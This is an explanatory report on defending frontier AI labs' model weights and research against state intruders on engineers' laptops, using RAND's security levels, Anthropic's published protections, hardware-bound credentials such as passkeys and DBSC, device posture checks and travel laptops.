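The engineers who administer the cluster can install software, change permissions and repair storage, so they may be able to remove a barrier that stops a researcher just by changing a setting. If a state controls such an engineer's laptop while its owner is logged in, or copies working administrator credentials from it, that access may lead directly to the weights even though they were never stored on the laptop.

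RAND recommends that no administrator be able to act alone. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, with no emergency override. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copy of the full weights. Level four adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the software that guards the weights takes effect. The wait is meant to guard against an intruder who uses several employees' devices to propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

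How much a second approver helps depends on how many people are authorised to approve. Suppose a state has an independent 5% chance of having compromised each authorised person's device.

| People with access | Chance that at least one device is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

Requiring two approvals cuts the state's chance of success by more than three-quarters with ten people, but by only about a fifth with 50. The 5% is invented, and assuming that compromises are independent favors the defender, since colleagues travel to the same conferences and a state with one engineer's contacts can use them to pick its next target. The table still shows why RAND's experts cared so much about the number of people with access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces that number aggressively,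 for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Approval can also fail through habit. If a trusted colleague asks for access every week, an approver may not notice that this week's request came from somebody else. The check works best when the approver confirms the request with the colleague through a different channel.

The objection holds fully against a company where one administrator can reach the weights alone. If the company enforces two approvals and hardware limits, one captured laptop is a useful first step, but the state still has to get past a second person and a slow connection.

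### Using a model without taking it

An engineer's login may give access to unreleased models, which an intruder can use without stealing their weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, but nobody took any weights.

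The way in stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have contained copied weights. An intruder with temporary use of a model can still save its answers and train another model on them, which RAND lists among the ways to steal a model's abilities. At level three, RAND recommends limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make.

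### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025 Anthropic published an account of the protections it calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It lists six routes an attacker might use, and the first is compromising employees' laptops, phones and other devices. The company had added more than 100 security controls, three of which bear directly on this route:

- Staff laptops run only approved programs, which blocks the less sophisticated kinds of malware.
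- An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- Limits on outgoing traffic slow the flow of data from the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic called the traffic limits "preliminary" and gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can work out how long a theft would take under them. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to eventually become tight enough to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before the company noticed. Setting the limits had already had another benefit, because it made Anthropic find out where its data was going.

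The two-person approval resembles RAND's level three. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below that level. The reviews fit the published account and are also a sign that OpenAI's weights are no better protected against a state.

### What it leaves out

ASL-3 covers criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and "undifferentiated" attacks by state-sponsored groups, meaning attacks not aimed at Anthropic in particular. It excludes nation-state attackers, sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence.

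Anthropic had widened its exclusion of insiders that same month. Until 14 May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. A cluster administrator fits that definition, so ASL-3 did not promise to guard against the engineer whose laptop would be most useful to a state. A state using that laptop was also outside the scope.

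Defences can still hinder an attacker the company left out of scope. A second approver is an obstacle to a spy too, but the company was not claiming that its defences would stop one.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

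The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can do the work of top research teams, it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's level four and adopt controls that would hold against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It thinks AI could plausibly reach the research threshold as soon as early 2027, so the gap between its commitments and its recommendations could matter within months.

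In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aims to substantially harden its internal systems by July 2027. By January 2027 it also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. These records might reveal an intruder using an engineer's account, provided the intruder behaves differently from the engineer.

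Isolated networks would give more protection, but Anthropic's position on them has changed more than once. *Previous goals* (2026) describes the company's plan to simulate, on a very small scale, how its work would run on isolated networks with limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the lost productivity, though it had put little work into physical security. It now plans to use isolated environments "in the near future" for some systems that answer requests.

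Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among those who would find model weights and training infrastructure valuable targets. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In 2024, RAND judged security level five, the standard for stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states, "currently not possible", and expected that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

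## How much do hardware-bound credentials protect?

Credentials are too small to be protected by limits on outgoing data, which work for model weights because the weights are so large. A company has to make stolen copies of credentials useless instead. Hardware binding does this well for logins and is starting to do it for browser sessions, but it is less advanced for SSH and cloud access. It protects much less against an intruder who controls the laptop while its owner is logged in.

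### A key that stays in the chip

Most recent laptops have a security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that can create and use cryptographic keys. On Windows machines it is usually the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on Apple devices it is the Secure Enclave. A physical security key, a small device that plugs into a USB port, has a similar chip.

The chip creates two matching keys. It gives the public key to the online service but never releases the private key. To verify the device, the service sends a random number, known as a challenge. The chip signs the number with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. Every challenge is different, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature.

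Someone who copies an engineer's whole disk gets any ordinary session tokens stored on it, but not a private key that has never left the device's security chip.

All this assumes that nobody can work out the private key from the chip's output. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw that let attackers do this for keys from one manufacturer's chips. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, collected SSH public keys that users had registered on three code-hosting sites. In January 2025 they still found 25 keys with the flaw among 17 million. They also showed that about 60 signatures from PuTTY, a popular SSH program, were enough to reveal one type of private key, a bug that PuTTY's developer has since fixed. Such flaws are rare, and an intruder on the device would usually find it easier to sign with the chip than to work out its key.

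### Logging in

A passkey is a login credential of this kind. The device signs the challenge together with the website's address, so a signature made for a fake page fails on the real one. TA419's fake sign-in page would have failed against an account that accepted only passkeys.

Apple and Google can copy some passkeys between a person's devices through a cloud account, so that losing a phone doesn't lock the owner out. A physical security key keeps its private key in one place, which makes it a better choice for staff with access to valuable systems. An account is only as secure as the weakest login method it accepts. If the login page offers a password and a texted code to anyone who has lost their key, a thief can choose that option too.

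Passkeys and security keys protect only the login. In a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, Weeden and Ho of IBM warn that attackers who fail at the login will target the tokens that services issue after it. The intruder who breached CircleCI stole one of these tokens.

### The session after login

Browsers usually keep session tokens in cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser and gets back with each request. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) ties those cookies to the security chip. Google designed it with Microsoft's help as an open standard. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome's guide for web developers, describes how it works:

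1. The engineer logs in, and the website offers to bind the session.
2. Chrome gets the chip to create a key pair and sends the public key to the website.
3. The website stores the public key with the session and replaces its long-lived cookie with one that expires after a few minutes.
4. When the short-lived cookie expires, Chrome pauses the engineer's next request and asks the website for a new cookie.
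5. The website replies with a challenge, and the chip signs it.
6. The website checks the signature and issues another short-lived cookie, and Chrome sends the paused request.

The engineer sees none of this. In the guide's example, the original cookie lasts 30 days and its replacement lasts 10 minutes. Report URI, a website security service, uses a replacement that lasts five minutes.

A thief who copies a 10-minute cookie at a random moment has about five minutes on average to use it, which is enough for someone who is ready. The hotel connection in the earlier example could carry 3.75 gigabytes in 10 minutes, far more than a researcher's notes take up, although a service may limit downloads to less than that. The protection is strongest when there is a delay between copying and use. If border officials copy a laptop and analysts open the copy the next day, every bound session on it will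 have expired.

### When the browser falls back to a longer-lived cookie

Rubery lists three situations in which Chrome may skip the renewal:

- Chrome can't reach the website's renewal address because of a network or server fault.
- The TPM is busy or fails to sign. Other programs share the chip, and too many renewals can exceed its limit.
- The short-lived cookie counts as a third-party cookie, meaning it belongs to a different site from the one the user is visiting, and the user has blocked such cookies.

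Chrome then sends the long-lived cookie if the website has left one in place. If there isn't one, it sends the request without a cookie, and the user will probably have to log in again. Rubery suggests that websites can keep a long-lived cookie so that a brief fault doesn't make a user appear logged out. The long-lived cookie is then used only to get new short-lived ones, and sensitive operations still require the short-lived cookie.

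The usefulness of a stolen long-lived cookie therefore depends on what the website accepts it for. The website may be unable to tell a genuine chip failure from a thief without the chip. If it lets the long-lived cookie open documents, it brings back the bearer credential that DBSC was meant to replace. A company guarding research could instead refuse access whenever the proof fails and accept that engineers will sometimes have to log in again. Weeden and Ho recommend that companies choose software that can require binding for highly controlled systems.

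Binding also never starts on a device without suitable hardware. The user gets an ordinary session and may not notice the difference.

With single sign-on, the login service and the chat service issue separate sessions, so binding the first does not bind the second. Even if both are bound, an intruder with brief control of the laptop could use the open login to obtain a new chat session that doesn't depend on the laptop's chip. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, addresses this by having both services use the same key. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, April 2026) still listed that as work in progress at Google. Until shared keys are widely available, a company that uses single sign-on can't assume that one bound login protects every service behind it.

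### Where it works so far

Chrome on Windows got the feature first. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a gradual rollout from version 145, and Google announced public availability in version 146 on 9 April 2026. The feature became generally available for Google Workspace, Google's office suite, on 28 May, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). It is on by default for Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows, and their administrators cannot turn it off. It also covers personal Google accounts.

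The macOS version has also shipped, but more slowly. Google's notes give version 147 for the start of the rollout, while TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) gave version 150 in August and said that only some users had the feature. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme reports testing his own Mac and finding that Google had put it in a comparison group without the feature. The rollout was still under way on 22 September.

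Coverage elsewhere is patchy. Zorz (2026), in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, reports that the chief technology officer of Vercel, a cloud platform for websites, said in November that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported DBSC. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, a guide updated to October 2026, reports that the feature is listed for version 147 of Microsoft's Edge. According to the same guide, Apple has announced nothing for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, takes a negative view. An engineer who reads company chat in a phone's browser, or works on a Linux laptop, probably still has ordinary sessions.

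Each website also has to add support. Report URI took just under four months, from its first code on 7 May 2026 to covering all logins on 1 September. Vercel is moving slowly because the apps that connect to its accounts need special handling. Token Binding, an earlier standard with the same aim, required deeper changes to websites and browsers, and few adopted it. Chrome's developers designed DBSC to be easier to add. A W3C review group objected that the design suits Google's current partners but will be harder to adapt later, according to the discussion that followed *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026).

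### Has session theft fallen?

Google says it has seen "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions protected by Device Bound Session Credentials (Ackerman et al.). It gives no figure and does not explain how it measured the reduction, so outsiders can't check its size or tell whether thieves moved to unprotected accounts.

The best published number measures coverage. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, found that 67.7% of Report URI's active sessions were bound three weeks after it began offering binding to everyone. Nearly a third would still have worked from another machine. Helme, who founded Report URI, points out that its users are mostly developers and security professionals, whose choice of browsers is unusual. AI engineers may be closer to that group than to the general public.

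Even a precise figure from Google would mostly describe criminals who steal sessions in bulk and sell them. A spy who wants one researcher's documents has more reason to keep access to the laptop and work from there.

### Tokens in apps and coding tools

Chat apps, command-line programs and coding agents often hold access and refresh tokens instead of browser cookies. Under a separate standard for these tokens, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the app creates a key pair and ties its tokens to it. Weeden and Ho explain that the app must sign every request, whereas DBSC requires proof only when a cookie needs renewing. A copied access token should therefore fail immediately. Using a refresh token also requires a signature, which matters because some refresh tokens last for months.

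DPoP doesn't guarantee that the key is in a chip. Weeden and Ho call keeping it there best practice, but an app could store the key in an ordinary file, and a thief who copied the disk would then get both the token and the key.

Many countries' open-banking schemes already require tokens tied to a key, but developer tools are less far along. Vercel said in November that it was working on DPoP, a method of tying tokens to a key, for its command-line program. The lack of this protection matters more on an AI engineer's laptop than on most, because a coding agent's saved sign-in can give access to the engineer's code as well as to the agent.

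### SSH keys in a chip

An engineer can keep an SSH key in the laptop's chip or on a physical security key, so there is no private key file to copy. Few people seem to do this.

Bäumer and colleagues counted about 17.5 million SSH keys on GitHub and GitLab in January 2025. At most about 72,000 of them, or 0.4%, were of the types specific to security keys. Those types made up less than 1% of the keys based on Ed25519, the most common modern algorithm, and about 3.5% of those based on one form of ECDSA, an older algorithm.

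That count misses keys stored in a laptop's own chip, which look like ordinary keys from outside. Of the key types in the study, a Mac's Secure Enclave can make only ECDSA keys. ECDSA keys made up 0.7% of the total, whether or not they were stored in chips, so that figure is a rough upper limit on the share held in Macs' chips. Windows chips can also make RSA keys, which are much more common, so the data don't give a useful limit for Windows.

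These keys belong to millions of hobbyists, students and professionals, and many of the keys are probably long out of use, so an AI developer could do far better. A company can also issue SSH certificates that expire after a few hours, which wouldn't show up in this data. Still, the figures suggest that engineers rarely choose hardware keys unless their employer requires them to.

A security key can require a touch before each signature. This helps against an intruder on the laptop as well as a thief who has copied its files, because the owner has to be there and might question an unexpected request. Engineers whose scripts or coding agents connect to servers all day will find this a nuisance and be tempted to turn it off.

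Some engineers also use agent forwarding, a setting that lets a server they have logged in to sign with the laptop's key for onward connections. The private key stays on the laptop, but the server can have messages signed with it while the connection is open. Bäumer and colleagues found two SSH programs that allowed this by default. A company that puts keys in chips should check this setting too.

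### Short-lived cloud credentials

Most temporary cloud credentials aren't hardware-bound, so their short life is the main protection. If an engineer's AWS credentials last an hour, a thief who copies them has half an hour left on average. If the credentials came from an unbound login session, the thief may be able to copy the session too and request new credentials until it expires. Short-lived credentials protect best when the login session used to request them is bound to the device.

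Companies are gradually adopting temporary credentials. Datadog found that 63% of organisations let people into AWS only through single sign-on or a similar arrangement in 2026, up from 59% in 2025 and 55% in 2024. The other 37% still had at least one user with a long-lived login. If that share kept falling by four percentage points a year, it would reach zero in about nine years. These figures cover only people logging in, not programs.

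### What frontier developers say they require

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 protections lists multi-factor login with hardware keys, enforced session timeouts and single sign-on, along with stricter rules for access to weights. The report does not mention chip-held SSH keys or device-bound sessions, but that is weak evidence about Anthropic's current practice, since the report is a high-level summary and predates DBSC's general release.

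Google, which trains frontier models, has made binding the default for its customers' accounts on Windows, but that does not show what it requires of its AI engineers. No frontier AI developer appears to have said publicly that all its staff must use chip-held SSH keys or bound sessions.

### What a copy gives and what live access gives

The table assumes that the thief has a readable copy of the disk and that the intruder controls the laptop while its owner is logged in.

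| On the laptop | Thief with only a copy | Intruder on the laptop in use |
|---|---|---|
| Login key held in hardware | Cannot log in with it | Can use sessions already open; a new login may need the owner's touch or PIN |
| Ordinary browser session | Works anywhere until it expires | Works |
| Bound browser session | Stops within minutes | Works |
| SSH key in an unprotected file | Works anywhere until someone removes it | Works |
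| SSH key in a chip | Useless | Works, unless each use needs a touch |
| Temporary cloud credential | Works until it expires, often within an hour | Works, and the intruder can often renew it |
| Documents, code and plain-text keys | Readable | Readable |

According to W3C's draft, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) will not prevent temporary access to a session while an attacker is on the device, because any program running as the user can probably still get signatures from the chip. DBSC also can't protect a session if the attacker had already tampered with the browser when the session began.

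DBSC ties such an intruder to the laptop. Without it, a copied 30-day session would work for up to 720 hours. If the engineer has the laptop open eight hours a day for 22 working days, an intruder who depends on it gets at most 176 hours, about a quarter as many. The access also ends soon after someone cleans or replaces the machine. If an engineer's laptop is out of their hands for an hour at a border, DBSC could limit an intruder to an hour's access instead of a month's, provided nobody left malware behind.

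W3C argues that malware forced to act locally is easier to detect, which is true for security software on the laptop because it has more activity to look for. But the online service has one less clue, because the intruder's requests now come from the engineer's own machine, probably in working hours, while a copied session might have stood out by connecting from an unfamiliar place. A company can't count on local detection to make up for this, since CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware on its engineer's laptop.

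Hardware binding also does not protect passwords or keys saved in files. Even if a company replaced every private key and every credential for cloud accounts, login services and vaults with one that is short-lived or held in a chip, the average machine in GitGuardian's recent sample would still hold about 60 of its 150 secrets.

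## How much do device checks and travel laptops protect?

Hardware binding ties a credential to one laptop but doesn't verify the laptop's condition. A device posture check does so in part, by testing whether the device is known to the company and correctly configured before granting access. A travel laptop stores little and can access little, so a compromise does the company less harm.

### Why companies started checking devices

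Companies used to guard the edge of their network and trust most of what was inside it. Once an attacker got past the edge, little stopped them from moving around. As staff began working from home and data moved to cloud services, the edge also became hard to locate.

Google's BeyondCorp system treats the company's own network as no more trustworthy than the public internet (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, *BeyondCorp*, 2016). Access depends on who the user is and on the state of the device. Software assigns each device a trust tier, and the device can open only applications whose minimum tier it meets.

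A managed laptop that has been offline for a while and lacks some minor updates may drop to a middle tier, which opens only some business applications. If it lacks a critical security update, or its antivirus software reports an infection, it may be limited to the services that repair it. Google can deny all access to a laptop it knows is lost or stolen.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the general version of this idea, known as zero trust, in August 2020. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) says a company should not trust a request just because it comes from the office network or a company-owned machine. The company should decide on access to each resource separately, so that approval for the chat service doesn't also open the code. A later NIST guide describes 19 example systems that the agency and 24 collaborators built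 from commercial products, so a developer can buy much of what it needs.

### What a check tests and when it runs

Google's checks compare its records of a device with what its software observes on it. The records include the device's owner and permitted users. The observations include the operating system version, the installed software, and the date and results of the last security scan. Google uses the comparison to establish both the device's current state and whether it is a legitimate Google device (Google, 2019).

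To reach a high tier, a device might need an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security updates and consistent data from every source. Google had more than 15 such sources in 2016. Their data often conflicted for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error or a part swapped during a repair, and staff sometimes lost access as a result. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

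The US National Security Agency's *Device Pillar* says every access request should trigger a device check. In practice, systems often rely on a recent result instead. Google, for example, works out each device's tier in advance and updates it when the device changes or stops reporting.

Microsoft's Intune, a service for managing company devices, can be much slower. By default, a device has 30 days to report before Intune treats it as non-compliant, according to Microsoft, though a company can set the period from 1 to 120 days. With the default setting, a laptop that stopped reporting on the first day of a two-week trip could still count as compliant when the engineer got home. Intune also counts a device as compliant if nobody has assigned it any rules, a default that Microsoft advises companies to change if access depends on the result. ASD, the Australian signals intelligence agency, points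 out in its guidance on cloud systems that a company may also allow a grace period, during which a device that has failed the check keeps its access.

The timing of device checks matters most for copied session tokens. If a service checks the device only at login, a thief who copies an ordinary token afterwards can use it without passing a device check, because the engineer's laptop has already passed.

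### Who reports the answer

Under Intune's ordinary rules, a device checks itself and reports its own status. This works well for finding laptops with missing updates, but less well against an intruder with enough control of the laptop to falsify the report.

Hardware attestation reduces this problem by basing part of the answer on evidence from the security chip. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes how it works on Windows:

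1. While the laptop starts, it records measurements of its start-up software in the TPM, its security chip.
2. An outside service recalculates those measurements from the start-up log and compares them with the values in the chip. It also confirms that the evidence comes from a genuine chip and that the expected security features are on.
3. The service issues a report, which the laptop passes to Intune.
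4. Intune compares the report with the company's rules, and the access system uses the result to allow or refuse the request.

An intruder who alters the start-up software would change the measurements, but the laptop takes them only when it starts. In Microsoft's example, a user who turns on disk encryption after starting the laptop must restart it before it counts as encrypted. A change that weakens security would presumably also go undetected until the next restart, and an implant that runs like an ordinary program might never show up in the measurements.

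Apple lists the properties of a Mac that its servers can confirm, including the serial number, the system version, whether secure start-up is on and whether the machine allows outside extensions to the core of its operating system. None of these describes the programs that are running.

A company can request a fresh attestation by sending a one-time code, but only once every seven days per device. Between those requests, it may get a stored answer. When an attestation fails, the company can't reliably find out why, because its only information comes from the device itself and may be false. Apple lists a network fault, compromised hardware or software, and a counterfeit device as possible causes, so a traveller's bad hotel internet can look the same as a tampered laptop. Apple suggests lowering the device's trust score, which might mean denying it some services or sending it for inspection.

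### A known device that somebody else controls

A passed check shows that the company knows the device and that it is configured as expected, but someone else could still control it.

Device checks are good at stopping the use of copied credentials on an unknown machine. The CircleCI intruder used a copied session from another location, and a device check on every request would probably have stopped this because CircleCI did not manage the intruder's computer. Google's BeyondCorp also guards against copying of the certificate that identifies a device. If the certificate turns up on a second machine, the software detects the duplicate and the mismatch in the other identifiers, and lowers the trust tier. Checks can also keep out managed laptops whose settings are out of date, as they were on OpenAI's two infected devices.

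A managed laptop with a well-hidden implant can still pass a device check, because it is in the inventory, its disk is encrypted and its updates are current. The check can take account of infections that security software reports, but not of those it misses, as happened at CircleCI. Rose and colleagues accept that an attacker who has both an employee's credentials and the company-owned device may still be able to open whatever the employee can.

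Passing the check is weak evidence that a laptop is clean, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 200 laptops comes back from a trip with an implant, and the check flags 30% of those, along with 2% of clean laptops because of clerical errors and missed updates. A laptop that passes has about a 0.36% chance of carrying an implant, down from 0.5%. One that fails has about a 7% chance, so most alarms are false. If the check caught 90% of implants, the chance after a pass would fall to about 0.05%. Protection against an intruder on a laptop in use depends almost entirely on how well the company can detect implants.

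Monitoring behaviour can catch some of what the device check misses. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and a system that raises an alert when the number passes 100. The system could also react to requests in the middle of the night. This should catch an intruder in a hurry, but an intelligence service that wants a few research notes has little reason to hurry. In the personnel example, an intruder who read another 25 records a day alongside the officer would bring the daily total to about 50 and have 550 records after 22 working days.

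### A laptop for the trip

A travel laptop is a separate machine that the company issues for a trip and takes back afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that countries often get into people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers can reach devices left in hotel rooms. If the laptop holds only the slides for a talk and a few documents for the trip, a copy of its disk can contain nothing more than those files and whatever the engineer adds while away.

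Even if a travel laptop's disk is empty, an intruder on it can reach nearly everything they could reach from the engineer's everyday laptop if the engineer logs in with the usual account and permissions. The company therefore has to restrict the machine as well. Using BeyondCorp's tiers, it could put travel laptops in a low tier that can open mail and the calendar but not the code repositories or the research cluster, whoever is logged in. Under NIST's model, a company can also refuse requests to its most sensitive systems from foreign network addresses.

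A travel laptop protects code better than it protects mail and chat, which can hold a lot. In a fictional example from RAND's study, Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on that data. In a company with no restrictions on sharing, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel with dozens of members. In a company that shares research only with those who need it, she gets a summary. If she then took a travel laptop abroad and opened her chat, the recipe would be there only in the first case.

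The arrangement is also easy to undermine. If a training run fails during a trip, the engineer will want access to the cluster, and an administrator may grant it. When Google moved its internal services to BeyondCorp, it gave every exception an owner and an expiry date. A company could do the same for travellers, with each exception expiring no later than the day of the flight home.

A travel laptop's biggest advantage over an ordinary one is probably that, after the trip, the company cancels its credentials and keeps it off the internal network. Storm-0558 apparently had to wait about a year before an engineer's device gave it access to Microsoft's network. An implant that arrives on the second day of a five-day trip gets a few days of restricted access on a travel laptop, but on the engineer's everyday machine it could get months of access to everything the engineer can open.

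Erasing the laptop between trips removes most of what an ordinary intruder leaves behind. On Apple devices it also removes the keys tied to the security chip, so the device needs new ones before it can again use services that rely on them. If a state has tampered with the hardware or the firmware (the low-level software beneath the operating system), erasing the disk may not undo it. A company that can't check for such tampering can keep the laptop for travel only or get rid of it.

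Device checks and travel laptops do not protect the engineer's phone. If the engineer brings it with its usual messages, contacts and login approvals, it still holds much of what a state would learn about people. A travel phone can reduce this exposure, but signing in to the usual messaging accounts can bring much of the material back.

### Cancelling access, and what stays lost

Revocation means cancelling a device's or a person's access before it would have expired. At Google, a change in a device's status typically took effect at the gateways in less than a second, but that delay starts only once somebody or something has marked the device as untrustworthy. CircleCI took 19 days to find out which laptop was compromised, and in cases like that the speed of the gateways hardly matters.

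Other systems may take longer to block a cancelled laptop. Apple's *Deploy Managed Device Attestation* leaves companies to decide how long a device's certificate lasts and whether services check that it is still valid. Services can also store an earlier access decision for a while to speed up repeated connections. A security team should know how long a cancelled laptop could keep using each important service.

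The team also has to know what was on the laptop. Help Net Security's *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints* (2026) announces a GitGuardian product that lists the credentials on each developer's machine, so that after an incident the team can see which services those credentials open and which credentials to cancel first. The product can also plant decoy credentials that raise an alarm when a thief tests them. This is a vendor's announcement and gives no figures on how many thefts the product has caught. The list should be short for a travel laptop, because the company chose what went on it.

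Companies can also try to destroy data remotely. RAND's level two for insights includes managing phones and laptops centrally and being able to erase them remotely, and level three adds the ability to destroy their encryption keys. But a remote command works only once the laptop connects, so level four includes copies of sensitive data that expire automatically, for instance when a project ends or the machine loses contact with the network.

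After the engineer's access is revoked, the intruder still has whatever they copied in readable form. The hotel connection in the earlier example carries 375 megabytes a minute, or about 125,000 pages of notes. Revoking access a minute after the copying starts would protect the rest of the archive, but the intruder would keep those pages, the contacts, and anything they had read and remembered. The company can then only assume that a rival knows and act accordingly, for example by warning colleagues or no longer counting on a method staying secret.

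### RAND's measures for devices and travel

RAND's benchmarks for protecting insights include device measures at every level and become much stricter about travel starting at level four. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Devices | Travel and remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software on key machines that detects and blocks attacks | Nothing specific |
| 2 | Disk encryption; central management with remote erasure | Nothing specific, beyond general security training |
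| 3 | Central proof that devices comply with the rules; no personal devices for AI research; no USB drives, with rare exceptions; periodic deep inspections | Access rules can take account of location and device posture |
| 4 | Hardened phones; frequent replacement of critical hardware | Travel restrictions and prior approval; remote access only from approved, fixed office locations |
| 5 | Insights stay within approved secure areas | No remote work on insights; travel restrictions, with bans for some roles or destinations; possibly housing on site |

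Level three's deep inspections cover firmware and settings and, where appropriate, include taking a device apart to look for hidden radios, storage or keyloggers, which record what a person types. Few other measures on the list look directly for implants that a posture check may miss. RAND recommends them periodically for selected high-sensitivity devices, and a company could reasonably add any laptop that has left its owner's sight on a trip.

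At level four, staff may not open protected research from a hotel or a shared office, even if the connection would work. An engineer at a conference could still carry a travel laptop for mail and slides, but would have to leave the research behind. Insider-risk teams would also watch for travel to high-risk places. At level five, RAND's overview mentions travel prohibitions, but its detailed list allows trips to high-risk places after a security review and with a senior manager's approval, and reserves outright bans for certain roles or destinations.

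These benchmarks are estimates of what each level would require, not records of what companies do. RAND's travel rules begin at least one level above OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported ratings for model weights, though either company could have stricter travel rules than its rating suggests.

### Is the protection worth the cost to research?

Measures like these were highly controversial among RAND's experts. Some held that they are necessary against capable states, while others stressed lost productivity, weaker collaboration and damage to the organisation's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the security need was real and the drawbacks were large, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the drawbacks for a particular company. Experts were similarly split over physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered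 these essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

Whether a trip is worth cancelling depends on how valuable the company's insights are and how likely the trip is to expose them. As a rough example, suppose cancelling costs the company $20,000 in lost contacts and missed discussions, and a compromise would cost it $140 million. The second figure is the thief's gain from the example laptop earlier, and the victim's loss could be larger or smaller. On these figures, cancelling would pay for itself if the chance of a compromise were above one in 7,000. For a junior engineer whose laptop exposes a tenth as much, the chance would have to be above one in 700.

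Nobody outside the intelligence services knows the true chance of compromise, so the calculation can't settle the dispute, but it does favour travel laptops, the cheaper measure. If a travel laptop costs $2,000 in equipment and inconvenience and prevents half of the loss, it pays for itself when the chance is at least about one in 35,000 for the first engineer and one in 3,500 for the junior one. A company that bans trips before issuing travel laptops is probably taking these steps in the wrong order, because a ban tries its researchers' patience more.

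The best argument for restricting travel anyway is that a laptop policy can't protect what engineers know. A researcher who stays home can't be drawn into conversation at a foreign conference. But people also talk at parties in San Francisco, and a company that restricts travel may lose some of its staff, and what they know, to a rival that doesn't.

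## How much would one device yield under weak, ordinary and strong protection?

A security team choosing between these measures can compare them with one rough calculation. For each asset, it multiplies three numbers:

- the chance that the asset is on the device or within its reach
- the chance that an intruder gets it before the company cuts off access
- what the asset is worth to the state

The device's yield is the sum of the results. The calculation assumes that an intruder who wants research already controls the laptop while its owner is logged in. Other intruders may take far less. The malware on two of OpenAI's devices, for example, sent out only credentials.

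### How long stolen access lasts

The time an intruder can use a stolen login is the shorter of two periods:

usable time = min(remaining life of the credential, time until revocation)

A Google web session lasts 14 days by default, and CircleCI took 19 days to shut off its engineer's account. With those figures, a session copied right after login works for 14 days, while a key with no expiry date works for all 19. A session copied at a random moment works for seven more days on average, but an intruder who is still on the laptop can copy a new one after the next login. Cloud logins expire after 16 hours by default, according to Google's *Control session length*.

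With a hardware-bound session, the intruder also has to wait for the owner to open the laptop. If the engineer has a travel laptop open for six hours a day on a ten-day trip, the intruder gets at most 60 hours of access. If the company notices the intrusion on the first day, the intruder gets at most six.

The nineteen-day figure comes from one company, while Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has data on many more. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the typical intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted 14 days before anyone noticed, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Victims found the first sign themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that intrusions using one stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average, although companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. That backdoor runs mainly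 on network equipment, which is harder to monitor than a laptop. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody found.

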